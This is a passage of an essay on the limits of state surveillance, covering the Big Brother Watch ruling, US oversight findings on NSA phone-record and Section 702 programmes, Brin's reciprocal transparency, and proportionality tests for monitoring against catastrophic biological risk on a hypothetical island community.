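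The judges divided bulk interception into four stages, which Panopticon's *The Grand Chamber, Bulk Interception and a Curate’s Egg* (2021) summarises. An agency first intercepts and stores messages, then applies search terms, then has analysts examine the results, and finally keeps or uses what they find. All four stages affect privacy, but the intrusion increases as the process goes on. The judges therefore required "end-to-end safeguards". A body independent of the government must approve the operation, officials must assess necessity and proportionality at every stage, and independent reviewers must be able to check the operation afterwards.

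Britain lost on three points. A minister had approved the warrants, the applications did not list even the categories of search terms, and analysts could search for an identifiable person without prior internal approval. The judges called the later oversight independent and effective, but did not think it made up for these faults.

The ruling set no firm limit on how much a government may collect. A separate opinion published with it points out that the court's eight criteria list subjects the law must cover, such as how long an agency may keep data, but set no minimum standards for them. A case note in the *American Journal of International Law*, also titled *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2022), describes the approach as highly permissive. A shared authority that copied this approach could meet much of what it requires by writing careful rules, even if those rules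 allowed it to read everyone's letters.

### Four conditions for checking everyone

These rulings come from different legal traditions, and some of them are too generous to the government, but together they suggest four conditions.

The first condition is that the monitoring has a limited purpose. An inspector who enters a laboratory to look for viruses should not copy the technicians' private letters. The authority could let her report someone held captive if she happens to see them, but if it let her use everything she saw, it would have a reason to order virus inspections whenever it wanted to find out about something else.

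Neutral selection prevents officials from singling out people they dislike. In *Burger*, the record did not show why the police had chosen that junkyard on that day. The authority could instead inspect every laboratory, or draw names by lot in front of delegates from the communities. If it drew 125 of 1,000 laboratories fairly each year, the chance of drawing Tern Island's five years in a row would be 0.125⁵, or about one in 33,000, so the elders would have good reason to complain if that happened.

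Prior authorisation means someone outside the inspectorate approves the purpose, places and duration of the checks before they begin. The approval can cover a whole programme, so a particular laboratory need not learn in advance that it will be checked.

The communities would learn from later review whether the inspectors kept to those terms. The reviewers need access to secret records, the power to stop a programme, and protection from the officials they review. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews American counterterrorism programmes, and left it without enough members to take official decisions. An archipelago should let the communities appoint the reviewers, and should suspend a programme automatically if the reviewers' seats are empty.

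### Was bulk collection needed?

That board produced some of the best public evidence on whether bulk surveillance works. Its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) examined a programme in which the National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of nearly every American phone call. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said.

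The Los Angeles Times' *Advisory panel calls for end to bulk collection of U.S. phone records* (2014) reports that the board could not identify any case involving a threat to the United States in which the NSA's phone records programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the programme had helped to identify one terrorism suspect, and the board thought the police would have found him anyway (Perez 2014). Two of the board's five members did not agree with the report's conclusions, according to ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*.

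In 2015 Congress replaced the programme with a narrower one that did little better, in which phone companies kept the records and the NSA requested those connected to particular suspects. Setzer reports in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA Call Detail Records Program* (2020) that the new programme led to one significant investigation between 2015 and 2019. Of 15 intelligence reports that used the records, only two gave the FBI information it did not already have. *The New York Times* put the programme's cost at $100 million.

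The board was much more favourable about a foreign-intelligence programme under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Analysts choose a foreigner abroad and collect messages to or from that person's email address or phone number. In July 2014 the board said the programme had provided the first lead to an unknown terrorist or plot in about 30 cases. Collection starts with a particular target, so it is not bulk collection in the same sense, but the number of targets grew from about 89,000 in 2013 to 246,000 in 2022. The programme also collects the messages of Americans who write to those targets. In 2023 a divided board again found the programme valuable, but wanted a court to approve searches of the results for information about Americans. The House of Representatives rejected a similar proposal in April 2024 in a tied vote.

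These findings suggest that surveillance is more useful when it starts from a lead. However, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation examined secret files and concluded that no combination of alternatives, such as informants and targeted interception, could replace bulk interception. The European Court of Human Rights cited his conclusion, but outsiders cannot check the files. His conclusion may also apply less to an archipelago than to Britain. Governments use bulk interception mainly to learn about people abroad, where they cannot send inspectors or demand a supplier's records. A shared authority could do both on every island.

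A poor record against terrorism also doesn't prove that a programme would fail to prevent something much rarer. If a programme would stop one catastrophic attack a century on average, its chance of going seven years without stopping any is

e^(−7/100) ≈ 93 per cent.

But ordinary terrorist plots were more common than that, and if the phone records were good at revealing hidden accomplices, they should have helped with some of those plots. The authority should at least expect a programme to work on lesser cases of the same kind before relying on a rare success.

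### Letting the watched watch back

The science-fiction writer David Brin thinks people should worry less about how many cameras there are and more about who can see the pictures. *The Transparent Society* (1998) begins with two cities full of cameras. In one, only the police see the pictures. In the other, any citizen can look through any street camera, and there are cameras in police headquarters too. Brin expects surveillance to spread whatever the law says, and he would rather live in the second city.

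A post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, argues in the same spirit that privacy laws have failed to restrain governments, partly because a little data can reveal a lot about a person, and that people would do better to track who uses their information. Its author wants citizens to film the police, put cameras in boardrooms and publish most recordings. He also wants fewer acts to be crimes, because laws that people tolerate when the police enforce them occasionally might be unbearable if cameras caught every offence. Brin left an approving comment under the post.

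On Tern Island, reciprocal openness could mean letting the elders see every search an official makes and watch the room where officials review the laboratory's sensor readings. If an official searched for "hymns", the elders would know by the evening. This would make abuse much easier to detect, and would subject officials to some of the scrutiny they ask others to accept.

The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in 2008 that equal visibility doesn't make people equally powerful. A police officer who sees your identity card can look up your record and perhaps arrest you, but seeing his card gives you no such power over him. Similarly, an official who learns that an elder drinks in secret might use that knowledge to influence a vote on the island's council, while an elder who learns the same about the official can do little except gossip.

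Being filmed may not change how powerful people behave. Researchers in Washington, D.C., randomly assigned body cameras among more than 2,000 police officers and in 2019 reported no detectable effect on use of force or complaints from the public. The footage may still have been useful as evidence, but citizens could not simply watch it and discipline the officer.

Openness can also hurt the people the harm floor is meant to protect. If everyone on Tern Island could see the clinic's records, the farmer would know that his niece had asked for help. Openness about a restricted technology can be dangerous too. The post on Practical Ethics imagines that if we tracked every gram of uranium, we could safely publish the plans for an atomic bomb. The post concedes that the example may be excessive, and it would be a poor model for viruses, which people can grow from a tiny sample.

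Brin's proposal works better if openness increases with power. Officials could work under cameras, publish their search logs after a short delay and answer to a court that can dismiss them, while the islanders keep their homes and medical records private. This gives the islanders most of the benefit of watching those who watch them, without requiring them to watch one another.

### When the feared harm is the end of civilisation

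The last step of the proportionality test may fail to limit surveillance when the stakes are extreme. If a measure lowered the yearly chance of a disaster that kills 8 billion people by one in a million, it would save an average of 8,000 lives a year. Even cameras in every home might seem proportionate if they saved that many lives. People could then justify almost any measure by describing a terrible enough disaster.

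The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy offers a way of balancing that avoids this. He grades both the importance of an aim and the damage to a right as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). He then multiplies each by the strength of the evidence for it, which is 1 if the claim is reliable, 1/2 if it is plausible and 1/4 if it is merely not evidently false. If the two principles are equally important in the abstract, the measure is justified when the first product is larger:

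| Measure | Aim × evidence | Loss of privacy × evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory sensors, where a plague is plausible | 4 × 1/2 = 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 | Justified |
| Home cameras, where a home-made plague is not evidently false | 4 × 1/4 = 1 | 4 × 1 = 4 | Not justified |
| Home cameras, where the danger is reliably established | 4 × 1 = 4 | 4 × 1 = 4 | A tie |

The first two results seem right, but the third does not, because people would surely accept cameras if they knew that billions would otherwise die. The scale puts the death of a few people and the death of everyone in the same "serious" category, so it protects privacy from exaggerated fears only by ignoring how large a disaster might be. Alexy allows finer scales, but the more weight they give to catastrophe, the more the original problem of exaggerated fears returns.

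It helps to credit each measure only with the risk it removes after milder measures are in place. Suppose the yearly risk of devastation is one in 1,000 with no checks, one in 10,000 with sensors and supplier controls, and one in 20,000 if the authority adds home cameras. The cameras deserve credit for

1/10,000 − 1/20,000 = 1/20,000,

which is a twentieth of the risk their supporters might quote. If the disaster would kill everyone, that is still 400,000 lives a year on average, so this doesn't rule the cameras out. Officials would still have to weigh that gain against the added risk of lasting tyranny, and two honest ones could reach opposite conclusions from slightly different guesses.

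The earlier steps, suitability and necessity, are more useful here because the authority can gather evidence about them. It could ask a trusted team to try the forbidden work at home with a harmless virus, and see whether they succeed and whether a camera would detect it. It could also install the laboratory sensors first and measure how many staged projects they miss. However many lives are at stake, home cameras are unnecessary if the team fails without a laboratory, and unsuitable if they cannot distinguish the work from cooking. The results would have to stay secret from would-be attackers, but a court and reviewers from several communities could see them.

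An emergency may leave no time for this. Even in *Camara*, the U.S. Supreme Court did not rule out prompt inspections without a warrant, and cited earlier rulings on quarantine and the seizure of spoiled food. If someone on Tern Island fell ill with an engineered virus, inspectors should be able to enter the laboratory and nearby barns at once and explain themselves to a court within days. A general fear that someone might be building a weapon is not that kind of emergency, because it could last forever.

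If the tests showed that one person with kitchen equipment could kill billions, and that only cameras in homes could stop him, they would pass the proportionality test. The authority's permission to use the cameras could still expire after a year, so officials would have to show again that the danger remained and that no filter, vaccine or better sensor had made the cameras unnecessary.
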